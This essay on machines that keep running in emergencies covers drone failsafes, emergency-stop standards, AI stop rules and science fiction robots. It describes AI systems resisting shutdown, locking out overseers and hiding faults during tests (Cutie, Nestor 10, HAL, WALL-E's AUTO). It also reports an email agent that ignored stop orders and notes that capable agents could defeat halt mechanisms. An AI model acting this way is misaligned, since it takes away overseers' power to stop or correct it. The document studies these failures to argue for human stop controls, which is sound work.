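# Machines that keep working in an emergency: automatic routines and the human power to stop them

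## How a machine carries on without orders, and how people stop it

Many machines run routines, which are sequences of actions set by a stored programme or schedule, and need no new order for each step. Warehouse robots, mine trucks, drones and spacecraft all work this way, which is usually what their owners want. In an emergency, however, the people who normally watch the machine may be sheltering or out of contact, or they may want it to do something that its programme does not contain. The machine will then carry on, stop or do something else, depending on choices that engineers made long before.

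### From the alarm to the restart

Suppose a warehouse robot has forty boxes left to fetch when a gas leak sets off the site alarm. The staff leave for a shelter room, and nobody touches the robot.

Whether the robot goes on to the next box depends first on what starts each task. If a worker has to load a tray or press a button before every trip, the robot runs out of work within minutes. If the end of one task starts the next, or a computer elsewhere sends the orders, the robot can keep delivering boxes on time with nobody in the building.

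A fire alarm may have no effect on a robot, because the robot's software receives no signal from the alarm unless somebody has connected the two. Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC*, a guide to the control software for the company's robots, describes a "fire alarm" mode that has no link to the building's real fire alarm. A user has to press a button on a screen and then confirm it. The robots finish handling the item they have begun, stop, and release their drive brakes so that people can push them aside. Finishing the item makes sense, since a half-gripped box is also a hazard. But the design relies on somebody to stop the robots when, in a real fire, that person should be leaving the building.

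The opposite design is also on sale. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises another company's module, which feeds the fire-alarm signal straight into the fleet software and sends the robots out of zones that the site has marked in advance, so nobody has to remember anything. The drawbacks are that a false alarm moves the whole fleet, and that in a real one the robots are driving while people are walking out.

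The network may also fail, or the person with the control screen may carry it out of range. Magazino's robots stop after several minutes without a connection, just as they do when someone presses the button. Drones have a wider range of responses because they cannot simply switch off in the air. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for open-source autopilot software, lists the possible responses in order of severity: ignore the loss, send a warning, hold position, return home, land, stop the motors, or turn off every controller, which may release a parachute. Most of them begin with a short hold, so that a person can notice and take over by switching flight mode. Before that hold, if the radio controller drops out during manual flight, the aircraft keeps following the last stick position it received until a timeout expires.

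DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* warns pilots who have disabled the response to a lost link that if the link drops while the drone is paused, the drone will hold until contact returns or the battery runs low. By contrast, ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, which covers a different autopilot, describes a flight termination that nobody can reverse once it has begun. A second processor can start the termination if the main one stops signalling.

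Robot systems differ in how they restart after an emergency. After somebody ends Magazino's fire alarm, every robot goes into an error state, and a person has to clear each one separately. The module for Mobile Industrial Robots lets the fleet resume its interrupted missions, which is convenient, but robots may set off again while someone is still kneeling in an aisle. Lawmakers have given restarting little thought, at least for AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none set out fully when operation may resume.

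### When nobody responds

A stop button works only if someone presses it, so engineers also build controls that act when an expected signal doesn't arrive. The simplest is the watchdog timer, which the University of Manchester's *Watchdog* explains for students. Software must report at intervals that it is still running, and if a report is late, the hardware forces a reset. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft that lacked this protection. Engineers had planned a watchdog but didn't have the resources to build it. A software upload then left out the fix for a defective countdown timer, the thrusters kept firing past their shutdown time, and the mission ended.

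A watchdog may, however, restart the machine rather than leave it stopped. Microchip's *Module Overview*, a chip manufacturer's manual, describes a timeout that returns the device to its power-on settings and restarts the application. Depending on what that application does at start-up, a robot that froze mid-task could begin work again with nobody watching.

A dead-man's control applies the same idea to a person. A train driver keeps a pedal or handle pressed, and if the driver lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall* is the official investigation of a case in which this failed. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall, in New South Wales, and the driver very probably became incapacitated soon afterwards. The train kept accelerating at maximum power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers.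 The railway had relied on the dead-man's system and the guard to deal with an incapacitated driver, and neither intervened. According to Research Data Australia, a commission of inquiry concluded that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal in position, which could happen even if the driver was unconscious.

US rules require many locomotives to have an alerter, whose timer resets when the driver does something; steady pressure on a control does not reset it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists the actions that count, including moving the throttle, the brake handles or the horn control. If the driver takes no such action in time, the alerter sounds and flashes. If the driver still does nothing, the brakes stop the train, according to the federal definition reproduced by CustomsMobile.

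Other systems go ahead unless a person objects. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a scale of automation on which a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the warehouse staff are in their shelter room and don't respond, a level 6 robot will therefore act on its suggestion, but a level 5 robot will not. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, for an older release of the autopilot, describes a similar default, under which a drone on a pre-planned mission kept flying after it lost its remote control.

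Acting without orders can be justified when a machine cannot simply stop. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft, Auto-GCAS, that warns the pilot of an impending collision with the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. If it did nothing instead, an unconscious pilot would die in the crash.

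### Work, protection and the safe state

The right response to silence depends largely on the routine's purpose. A production routine is meant to get work done, such as fetching boxes, hauling ore or carrying passengers. A protective routine is meant to prevent harm, as when a reactor shuts down or Auto-GCAS pulls an aircraft away from the ground. Interrupting a protective routine may cause the harm it was meant to prevent, whereas interrupting a production routine often wastes only time and money, though some industrial processes are dangerous to interrupt.

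Either way, the machine needs a safe state, a condition in which a machine or process can remain without causing harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez points out, such rules rarely specify what counts as one. For the warehouse robot, standing still with its brakes off will usually do. The safe state is less obvious for a spacecraft. NASA's *Fault Protection* describes a response called safing, which ends the stored sequence of commands and cuts power to non-essential equipment but, with some exceptions, keeps the radio links open in both directions so that the craft can still receive orders. According to *Fault protection techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the purpose of such a mode is to provide a low-power, predictable state in which engineers can diagnose the fault.

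A fail-safe machine goes to its safe state when something breaks. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a failure, because stopping would be worse. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the plane cannot stop safely in mid-air.

An override is a command that displaces what the machine would otherwise do. Final authority is both the right and the practical ability to prevail when person and machine disagree. Small details of the controls can leave a person with the right but not the ability. During the hold that follows a lost link, for example, a PX4 pilot cannot take over by moving the control sticks, because only a change of flight mode counts as an override. A pilot without the correct switch therefore has no way to take over.

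### Interrupting a robot at work

An override can also do more than stop the machine. Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressMM*, review robots that accept interruptions mid-task. A person could ask a service robot called CoBot what it was doing, cancel its task, give it a new one to do immediately, or schedule one for afterwards. Another system generated steps to undo the robot's earlier actions where necessary, then continued with the corrected instruction. A third updated only the part of the plan affected by the intervention, so the robot arm did not have to stop and replan from scratch.

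ExpressMM runs on a wheeled robot with an arm. When a person speaks a new instruction, a model that processes images and language receives it along with the camera's view and the conversation so far. The model then produces a new sequence of actions, which replaces whatever remained of the old one. Completed actions stay in effect unless the new plan reverses them.

This approach suits a workbench better than a fire. The instruction must pass through a microphone, a speech recogniser and a large model before the arm changes course, and any of them can fail or be slow. The evidence comes from live demonstrations of an assembly task, after which observers rated the robot as predictable and safe. Those impressions do not show how it would respond to a shout in a noisy, smoke-filled hall.

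### Three situations that look alike

A robot in the shelter room may keep fetching boxes because nobody can give it an order, because an order had no effect, or because two people gave it different orders. The difference matters a great deal, but the robot looks the same to people in the room in all three cases.

Mars rovers regularly work when nobody can give them orders. Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands. JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023) explains that hot gas from the Sun could corrupt the commands and lead to unexpected behaviour. Thompson (2025), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*, describes the preparations for the break from 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026. Engineers parked the Curiosity rover safely on a ridge and stopped using the instruments on its arm. They had sent the plan for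 the whole period a couple of weeks earlier, and a few background observations continued throughout. People had chosen everything the rover did during the break in advance, and had kept the tasks modest.

An Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after its pilot and autopilot worked against each other. According to Inagaki, the pilot unintentionally selected go-around, the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away, during the final approach. The pilot then decided to land and pushed the nose down, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the mode. The autopilot, still following the earlier, mistaken instruction, treated the push as a disturbance and corrected for it with the stabiliser. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft eventually stalled. A sufficiently capable AI agent can go further, Perez observes, by modelling the mechanism meant to halt it and acting to defeat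 it, whereas a train resists stopping only through its momentum.

Conflicting orders are a separate problem that even a perfectly obedient machine does not solve. In the warehouse, the safety officer may want every robot stopped while the fire brigade wants the main aisle clear. When two failures happen at once, PX4 takes the more severe response, but no such ranking exists for people. The number of people who can give orders is also growing. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's law on machinery, provides for a supervisory function on autonomous mobile machines. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, says this function lets a remote supervisor receive information about the machine and stop it safely. Somebody then has to decide whether the remote supervisor outranks the worker in the aisle.

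### Five views and three questions

There are five views on how to design machines for emergencies. One is that people must be able to stop any machine at any time, above all through an emergency stop, a control that a person triggers with a single action and that takes precedence over the machine's other functions. Another is that a protective routine should finish once it has begun, since a frightened or mistaken person may interrupt an action that is saving lives. A third, more commercial view is that production should continue while people shelter, which also has a safety argument, since a machine can't injure anyone if nobody is near it. Supporters of trading authority, which means passing control between person and machine during operation, want final authority to depend on the situation. Finally, some theorists want the machine itself to work out when to show deference, a disposition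 to let a person decide whether it acts or stops.

They differ on whether it is safe to stop, whether a person or a machine judges better under pressure, and whose order counts when more than one person can give one.

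## Stories of machines that carry on

Science fiction writers described these conflicts before factories had robots. Their stories work as thought experiments because the author sets every condition, including which routine continues, where the people are, why orders fail to stop the machine, and whether anyone is harmed. Isaac Asimov's *Reason* (1941) deserves the closest look because its robot locks out the people in charge during an emergency and then does the job better than they could have.

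### A robot holds the beam

*Perfect Servants*, a Troynovant essay comparing two writers' robots, lists the Three Laws that Asimov's robots follow, in order of priority. A robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless obedience would break the First Law. It must also protect itself, unless that would break either of the first two laws. A robot will therefore disobey an order whenever it thinks that following it would get someone hurt.

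In *Reason*, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, look after a space station that beams energy to the planets. They have just assembled QT-1, or "Cutie", a robot that should eventually replace human crews. According to LitCharts' *I, Robot*, Cutie has a week of memories and doesn't believe that two such flimsy creatures could have built it. It decides that the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master, created everyone aboard, and the other robots come to believe this too.

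The trouble begins when Powell signals the engine room to shut off the beam to Mars so that the robots can do maintenance on part of the equipment. Donovan goes down, finds them bowing to the generator, and cannot get any of them to start work. When he spits on the generator, Cutie bars both men from the control room and the engine room.

An approaching electron storm could knock the Earth beam off course, and the beam could then destroy hundreds of square miles. The engineers build another robot in front of Cutie to prove where robots come from, but Cutie replies that they only put the parts together. When they point to the station's books about Earth, Cutie says that the Master supplied those. The two men can do nothing when the storm arrives. Afterwards Cutie shows them readings confirming that the beam stayed focused on the receiving station throughout. Cutie says that it merely kept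 the dials level, as the Master wished.

The engineers were on the same station as Cutie, and it understood everything they said, but it disobeyed their orders because it did not accept that they had the right to give them.

### Why the engineers leave it in charge

Powell explains the robot Cutie's behaviour near the end of the story, which appears in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). A steady beam protects people on Earth. Cutie can keep the beam steadier than the engineers can, so the First Law, which outranks their orders, requires it to shut them out. Cutie doesn't know this and has invented a religion to explain what the Law makes it do. Donovan asks how they can trust it with the station if it doesn't believe in Earth. Powell asks whether it can handle the station and, since it can, doesn't care what it believes.

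*Asimov's "Reason"* (1997), a critical essay, quotes another of Powell's points, that Cutie works from dials, instruments and graphs, which are all the engineers ever had to go on. Gunn (2021), in *I, Robot by Isaac Asimov*, says that the religion makes the robot's work even more reliable.

Powell has a reasonable case for leaving Cutie in charge, at least for the night of the storm. Nobody else aboard could have held the beam as well, and an engineer who forced a way into the control room might have killed a great many people. But the storm does little to justify his later decision to leave Cutie in charge indefinitely.

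If the First Law governs Cutie, as Powell believes, the beam stays on Earth during the storm. It also stays on Earth if Cutie cares only about keeping the dials level, because people built the dials so that level readings mean the beam is on target. Both explanations predict this result with equal confidence, so the storm should not change how strongly Powell believes his own. The result is some evidence of Cutie's skill, but not much, since a robot that loses the beam in half of all storms has an even chance of getting through its first.

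To separate the two explanations, the engineers would need a case in which keeping the dials level hurt people. One example would be a fire at the receiving station, with Earth radioing for the beam to be switched off. A human crew would switch it off, but Cutie thinks Earth is an illusion and would probably explain the message away, as it did the books. Another example would be a dial that had become inaccurate. The storm itself may have been a mild case of this kind. The engineers could switch off the Mars beam for maintenance, so a crew in control might also have switched off the Earth beam until the storm passed, losing some power but avoiding the danger, an option Cutie had no reason to consider.

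The story also contains some evidence against Powell's theory. When the engineers leave, Cutie believes that they are going to their "dissolution" and sadly lets them go. A robot that applied the First Law to its own beliefs would have tried to stop them. Powell could reply that the Law works underneath those beliefs, at a level where Cutie somehow registers that the men are really going home. But then anything Cutie did would count as obedience, and no observation could show that it had gone wrong.

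Teaching notes from UNC Charlotte describe the robot Cutie as a rationalist who trusts deduction over observation, and add that the engineers may be rationalists too, since they take the Three Laws for granted. *A Flawed Ideal*, a student essay by Wecker (2020), argues that when someone reasons from assumptions based on a narrow view of the world, there may be no sign that their conclusions are wrong. This argument applies equally to Cutie and to Powell, one of the engineers.

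His plans would make an error harder to catch. He wants to bring in new QT robots, let them learn the cult from Cutie and move them to other stations, so any hidden flaw would be in all those stations at once. Each robot would have a switch that shut it off within the week, but only so that someone could move it. He also tells their relief, Muller, nothing about the lockout, although Muller has just said that the robot had better be good before it touches the controls. In the next story of the collection, *Catch That Rabbit*, the same two engineers meet a mining robot that passed every laboratory test and works perfectly while they watch, but has brought back no ore three times when they weren't watching.

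Cutie may still have been right to refuse during the storm, and theorists have since worked out conditions under which a machine does better to ignore an order. The engineers' mistake was to leave the robot in charge permanently after one success, without any way to stop it and without warning the next man who might need to.

### Routines that outlast their purpose

Ray Bradbury's *There Will Come Soft Rains* describes an automatic house in California on 4 August 2026, after a nuclear attack. Only silhouettes of the family remain, on a burnt wall. The house cooks their breakfast, scrapes it into the sink, runs their bath and lights a cigar. Most of these tasks start by the clock, so they continue without the family. In the evening a voice asks Mrs McClellan which poem she would like and, when nobody answers, picks one at random. This resembles level 6 of Inagaki's scale, at which a computer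 goes ahead unless somebody objects.

For most of the day the routine only wastes food and water. But when a dog comes home thin and covered in sores, the front door recognises its voice and opens, and the dog then dies outside the closed kitchen door while the stove makes pancakes. The house has routines for letting the dog in and cleaning up its mud, but apparently none for feeding it.

That night a falling branch spills cleaning solvent over the stove, and the house catches fire. Sprays and pumps fight the flames until the water runs out, because baths and dishwashing have been draining the reserve for days. Every routine worked as intended, but nobody had given firefighting priority over washing-up when both used the same supply. A chemical foam then drives the fire back for a while, but flames get into the attic and destroy the computer that directs the pumps, so more water might not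 have saved the house. As the building collapses, the stove is cooking eggs by the dozen.

In Bradbury's story, people destroyed the city and one house kept running on its timetable. The machines don't take over, although the summary of NPR's *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026), which marked the passing of the story's date, credited Bradbury with predicting that they would. Scalar's *there will come soft rains* (2017) is closer to the story in finding ambivalence and anxiety about technology, but it also refers to the machines' agency, and the house has very little.

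In Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955), the people served by a similar routine are still alive. According to Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* page, a network of automatic factories has supplied the population since early in a world war. The war is over, and nobody knows how to command the network any longer. The survivors want to shut it down because it is using up the last of the minerals and because they want to run their own lives.

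They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They put the goods back on the truck, and it tips them off again. Then they write on a complaint form that the milk is "pizzled", a made-up word, and the factory sends a talking machine to find out what it means. O'Neill, who leads the effort, can now tell the network to stop. The machine replies that shutdown begins only when the network's output merely duplicates outside production, and that there is no outside production. There can't be any, because the network controls all the equipment. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to be sure that nobody starved, but the factories' own operation prevents the shutdown condition from being met, and people have no other way to stop them.

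The survivors then pile up tungsten where two factories short of it will both find it. The factories go to war and suspend all deliveries. Thirteen months later, the settlers are wearing coarse homemade clothes and using horse-drawn carts. Their local factory is a ruin, except for a sealed level far below that is still running.

*Autofac (short story, streaming episode)* (Robotics Through Science Fiction, 2018) objects that the factories are too stupid to notice that they are overproducing, yet clever enough to adapt to every attack. The short story only partly supports this. The network takes regular samples and concludes that the area needs milk, and the settlers' hardship after deliveries stop suggests it was right. Its narrower failure is that, although clever about production, it has no discretion over when to stop.

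The same review gives a real example for comparison. General Motors opened its Saginaw Vanguard plant in 1982 and staffed it mainly with robots. The plant won awards while making parts for cars that weren't selling. The managers were able to close it because of excess capacity, but they didn't do so until 1992, ten years after it opened.

### Too much protection, and too little

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding* magazine, 1947), a new shop sells robots called humanoids under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They do every task faultlessly, but they put guarding people ahead of obeying them and see harm nearly everywhere. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, they end up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* adds that they lobotomise people who will not comply.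 The operation removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebelling, according to Troynovant.

Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, places Williamson's story in a conversation among science fiction writers, whose stories often comment on earlier ones. The story is an effective answer to Asimov. Troynovant points out that Williamson's motto makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws, and a robot that took a broad enough view of harm could become a tyrant while following either.

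The people in this story are healthy and at home, and they object clearly. Their objections fail because the humanoids treat the wish to take risks as another danger. The surgery then destroys the evidence that anything is wrong, so a survey of the humanoids' patients would find no complaints.

A machine should sometimes protect people against their will. A pilot who has blacked out in a dive cannot consent, and Auto-GCAS flies the escape manoeuvre anyway. But that takes seconds, and afterwards the pilot can fly the aircraft again, whereas the humanoids never reach a point at which the danger is over.

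Asimov's *Little Lost Robot* begins with people who have found their robots' protection intolerable and reduced it. Scientists at Hyper Base, a remote research station, sometimes expose themselves to gamma radiation that is harmless for short periods. Before the change, the nearest robot would rush in to drag the person out. If the field was weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until someone had cleared all the robots away. A stronger field destroyed the robot. Staff ordered the robots to keep out, but orders rank below the First Law. The robots argued that a person who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. Their worry was reasonable, but the base had recorded only two accidents, neither of them fatal.

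The government therefore obtained a few robots with only half of the First Law. They may not injure a person, but they don't have to prevent an injury. This solves the problem of needless rescues, but Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, sees that it also makes a killing possible. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight over somebody, knowing that it was quick enough to snatch the weight away, and then choose not to.

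The immediate crisis begins when a tired physicist, Gerald Black, insults one of the modified robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to go lose itself. It hides among sixty-two identical-looking normal robots and lies when Calvin questions it. Her colleague Bogert says that no new order can override the old one, because Black had the best right to command the robot and spoke with the greatest possible urgency. Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three robots, which cost $30,000 each, but Bogert and the general in charge refuse.

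Calvin's tests show how hard it is to find a fault in a machine that is trying to conceal it. In the first, a weight falls towards a seated man and a force beam knocks it aside. Normal robots are compelled to leap to the rescue, and Nestor 10, which is not, leaps with them to avoid discovery. Calvin then adds cables that the robots believe will electrocute them. All sixty-three stay seated, because one of them has persuaded the others that they would be destroyed before they could save the man. For the last test she has the robots kept apart, and Bogert tells each one that gamma rays will block the path. Only Nestor 10 has learned enough physics to recognise that the radiation actually present is harmless, and it gives itself away by moving. When it attacks Calvin, Black floods the room with gamma rays for five seconds, enough to disable the robot without hurting her.

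Black had to improvise an emergency stop because the base had none. Gunn describes the original problem as a "too-sensitive" First Law. One kind of radiation in one workplace was causing false alarms, but the designers removed the robots' duty to rescue people from all dangers, not just that radiation.

### Secret orders and old ones

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL predicts that an antenna part will fail, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it. They agree in private to disconnect HAL if it proves to be mistaken. HAL reads their lips through a window. It kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, then refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back aboard, saying the mission is too important for him to put at risk. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock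 and shuts HAL down one module at a time.

A recorded message then reveals the purpose of the voyage, which only HAL had known during the flight. The sequel, *2010*, attributes the murders to a conflict between HAL's task of reporting information accurately and its orders to conceal that purpose. On this account, the crew's orders competed with instructions they had never seen, from officials who outranked them. HAL is also an early example of Perez's worry that a capable machine could work out how people plan to halt it and act before they do.

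The autopilot in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) disobeys for a simpler reason. AUTO steers a ship where people have lived for centuries since leaving a polluted Earth. When a living plant shows that Earth can support them again, the captain orders a return, but AUTO refuses and confines him to quarters. It is following a secret order from the company that organised the evacuation, whose chief executive had concluded that the clean-up had failed and nobody should come back.

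That order was probably sensible when the executive gave it, but it had no expiry date and specified no evidence that would cancel it. The executive was long dead by the time of the film. By contrast, the instructions engineers left for the Curiosity rover covered less than a month, after which people were back in contact. The captain eventually fights his way to a switch on AUTO and turns it from automatic to manual, so the ship's designers had at least provided an override.

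### The seven stories compared

| Story | What carries on | Where the people are | Why no order prevails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reason* | Holding an energy beam on target | Aboard, locked out | The robot denies their authority | Good in one storm |
| *There Will Come Soft Rains* | Housework by the clock | Dead | Nobody is left to give one | Waste, and too little water for the fire |
| *Autofac* | Making and delivering goods | In nearby settlements | Shutdown depends on a condition that cannot arise | People have supplies but lose minerals and control |
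| *With Folded Hands* | Guarding people from harm | At home, objecting | Protection outranks obedience | Safety without freedom |
| *Little Lost Robot* | Needless rescues, then hiding | On the same base | The First Law, then an earlier order, takes precedence | Lost work, then an attack |
| *2001* | A secret mission | Aboard | The mission outranks the crew | Four deaths |
| *WALL-E* | Staying away from Earth | Aboard | An older order outranks the captain | People survive but cannot go home |

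Only Bradbury's house has nobody to give it an order. In the other six stories, the machine can hear people but its rules or beliefs give their words too little weight, so a stronger radio link would not have helped.

A single consistent story is enough to show that two rules can conflict. The shared water supply in Bradbury's house is a design fault even though the house is fictional, and an engineer can check a real site for the same fault. *Autofac* suggests asking whether a machine's shutdown condition can be met while the machine is running, and *WALL-E* suggests asking who can withdraw an order after the person who gave it has gone.

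Seven misfires in seven stories cannot be used to estimate how often real machines fail in this way, because writers need a plot and so choose cases in which something goes wrong. According to Gunn, Asimov had tired of tales in which artificial creatures turn on their makers, so he gave his robots safeguards like those builders put on stairs and steam engines. But his plots depend on those safeguards misfiring.

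Authors also decide what their machines can do and how events turn out. Cutie has never seen Earth, but if Powell is right, it protects the people there without knowing they exist. No engineer could count on a machine to do that. Asimov could just as easily have let the beam drift and burn a city without changing any of Cutie's beliefs.

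## The case for a human power to stop at any time

Asimov's engineers could not stop Cutie because it obeyed only those it believed were entitled to give orders. The obvious remedy is a control that works whatever the machine has concluded. People who want such a control on every machine argue that somebody will have to answer for the outcome, that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a machine may be unable to detect when it is wrong about the world.

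### Responsibility and surprise

The classic version of the argument comes from aviation. By the late 1980s computers did much of the flying on new airliners, and Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, drew up principles for NASA on how they should work with pilots. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because that pilot bears final responsibility for the flight's safety. Billings infers that the pilot must also be in command of the automation. To command a flight, Billings argues, pilots must take an active part in it, and for that they need a steady flow of information. The automation must also behave predictably, since pilots recognise a fault by comparing what the system is doing with what it normally does.

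David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, took the same position. Inagaki credits both researchers with the principle that people must keep final authority over automated systems. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, Dekker recalls Billings's moral argument that human controllers need full authority over what happens if they will take the blame in the end.

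That is a good argument for keeping responsibility and authority together, but it doesn't settle who should have them. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that accepted liability for everything its machine does could claim the authority too. So the answer depends largely on whether a person at the scene can do something the designers could not do in advance.

Billings thought so, and pointed to failures that nobody had planned for, including the catastrophic engine failure of a DC-10 at Sioux City and the failure of a Boeing 737's fuselage over Hawaii. Billings argued that people can cope with such events because they can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience, whereas computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood fields. This contrast was fair in 1991 but is much less so now, and anyone who relies on it today has to show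 that a particular machine handles surprises badly.

A person doesn't have to be better than the machine to be a useful check on it. If a machine mishandles one emergency in a hundred, and a person with a stop button catches half of those failures in time, accidents fall to one in two hundred, even if that person would do far worse than the machine alone. But if the person also panics and stops the machine in one of every hundred emergencies it was handling well, there will be about two needless stops for every accident prevented. That is worth accepting in a warehouse, but it may not be where stopping can itself kill people.

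For Billings's pilot, being in command means switching off the automation and flying by hand, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. This takes skill, whereas the warehouse worker only has to press a button.

### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, focus on machines that act on a mistaken model of the world. They draw on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model matches the real world, so it does what is right for the situation in the model, which may be terrible in the real one.

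Dekker and Woods call a machine "strong" when it has the authority to act on its own, sometimes against the people operating it, and "silent" when operators cannot easily find out what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. They add that such systems are often hard to redirect, so an operator who has noticed the problem still doesn't know how to stop the machine. Their main example is the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down.

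Inagaki describes an earlier incident that shows how much harm an automatic system can cause just by not showing its operators what it is doing. In 1985 a Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when one engine failed and the aircraft began to swing to one side. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, but gave the pilots no sign of how much it was correcting. They were watching the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and the captain regained control only at 9,500 feet.

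The captain had the right to take over and a working switch, but did not know what the autopilot had been counteracting. The crew of an Airbus A320 that hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992 knew even less about what their autopilot was doing. They had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the setting as 3,300 feet per minute, a much faster descent. They could have intervened throughout the descent, but did not notice the error until the last second.

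Both cases suggest that the power to stop is of little use without the information that Billings wanted to go with it, though neither is an argument against the power itself. Dekker and Woods would agree. They object to counting only the control software as "the automation", which lets a company claim after a crash that no part of it failed. In their view, the sensors, the alerts and the means of taking over are all part of the system, and engineers should list wrong, strong and silent behaviour among the main ways it can fail.

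Their evidence consists of accidents. These show that the danger is real and can kill hundreds of people, but not how often a machine with the same authority prevented a crash when its information was correct.

### Stopping one robot arm in three ways

Factory machines have long had physical controls that let people stop them. The international standard ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function of the machine in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so a person has to give a separate command. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protection, not a replacement.

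Pressing the stop button does not necessarily make the machine freeze. Another standard, IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A robot arm might be swinging an 80-kilogram engine block towards a bench at two metres per second when a worker sees a colleague reach into its path and hits the button.

In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once. On a typical industrial arm, springs then clamp the brakes shut. Each joint brakes separately, so the arm may swing off its planned path as it slows. It may also sag if a brake is worn. The block could be a bigger problem, because an electromagnetic gripper on the same power supply lets go, and the 80 kilograms of metal keep moving towards the bench or the colleague. A gripper that needs power only to open keeps its hold.

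A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm under control and cuts the power only once the arm is still. The block stays steady, but the arm needs room to stop. If it slows evenly over half a second, it travels another half a metre, and the colleague's hand may be in the way. The stop also depends on the motors and their controller, either of which may be faulty. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power if the arm hasn't stopped by a deadline.

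A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors keep holding the block in the air. Work can resume quickly, and the brakes don't have to hold the load. But a fault or stray command could move the arm while somebody is leaning under it. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause in production, but ISO 13850 permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

If the arm's controller has failed and is flinging the block about, category 0 is probably the best choice. If the controller is working and the gripper might drop its load, category 1 is better. An engineer, not the worker at the button, chose the category months or years earlier, after assessing the risks that seemed likely. Even this most direct form of human control therefore relies on a designer's guess about the emergency, which may turn out to be wrong.

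The stop may also leave somebody trapped. If the arm has already pinned the colleague against the bench, clamping the brakes keeps the colleague there. ISO 13850 therefore requires that the stop not interfere with any means of freeing trapped people, such as a control that releases the brakes by hand.

### The same power over software

Perez notes that Congress required brakes on interstate trains in 1893 so that the engine driver could control the train's speed. The European Union's AI Act extends the idea to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), people must be able to interrupt these systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act gives this power to the people whose job is to oversee the system, whereas anyone nearby can press the factory's red button. The article doesn't distinguish between an abrupt stop and a controlled one, so the engineer would still have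 to choose between them for the robot arm.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than a hundred contributors, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and other tools. Under its principle of interruptibility, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. The report recommends several degrees of intervention, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off permanently. It also says developers should put the stop control outside the agent's own reasoning.

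Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes a case in which orders to stop failed. A researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. From her phone, she repeatedly ordered it to stop, but it continued until she shut down the program by hand. Her orders needed the agent's cooperation, as Powell's needed Cutie's, but she could shut down the program whether or not the agent cooperated.

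Perez offers some evidence that such gaps are common. Two language models classified about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and Perez kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system. Collections of harmful incidents tend to leave out systems that somebody stopped in time, so successful stops are probably more common than the 80 per cent figure suggests. This omission has less effect on the finding about what was missing.

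OpenAI has built one of the more elaborate stops, a central system called Control Room. It can halt a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which covers precautions for OpenAI's most advanced models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system connects every research job that runs a model.

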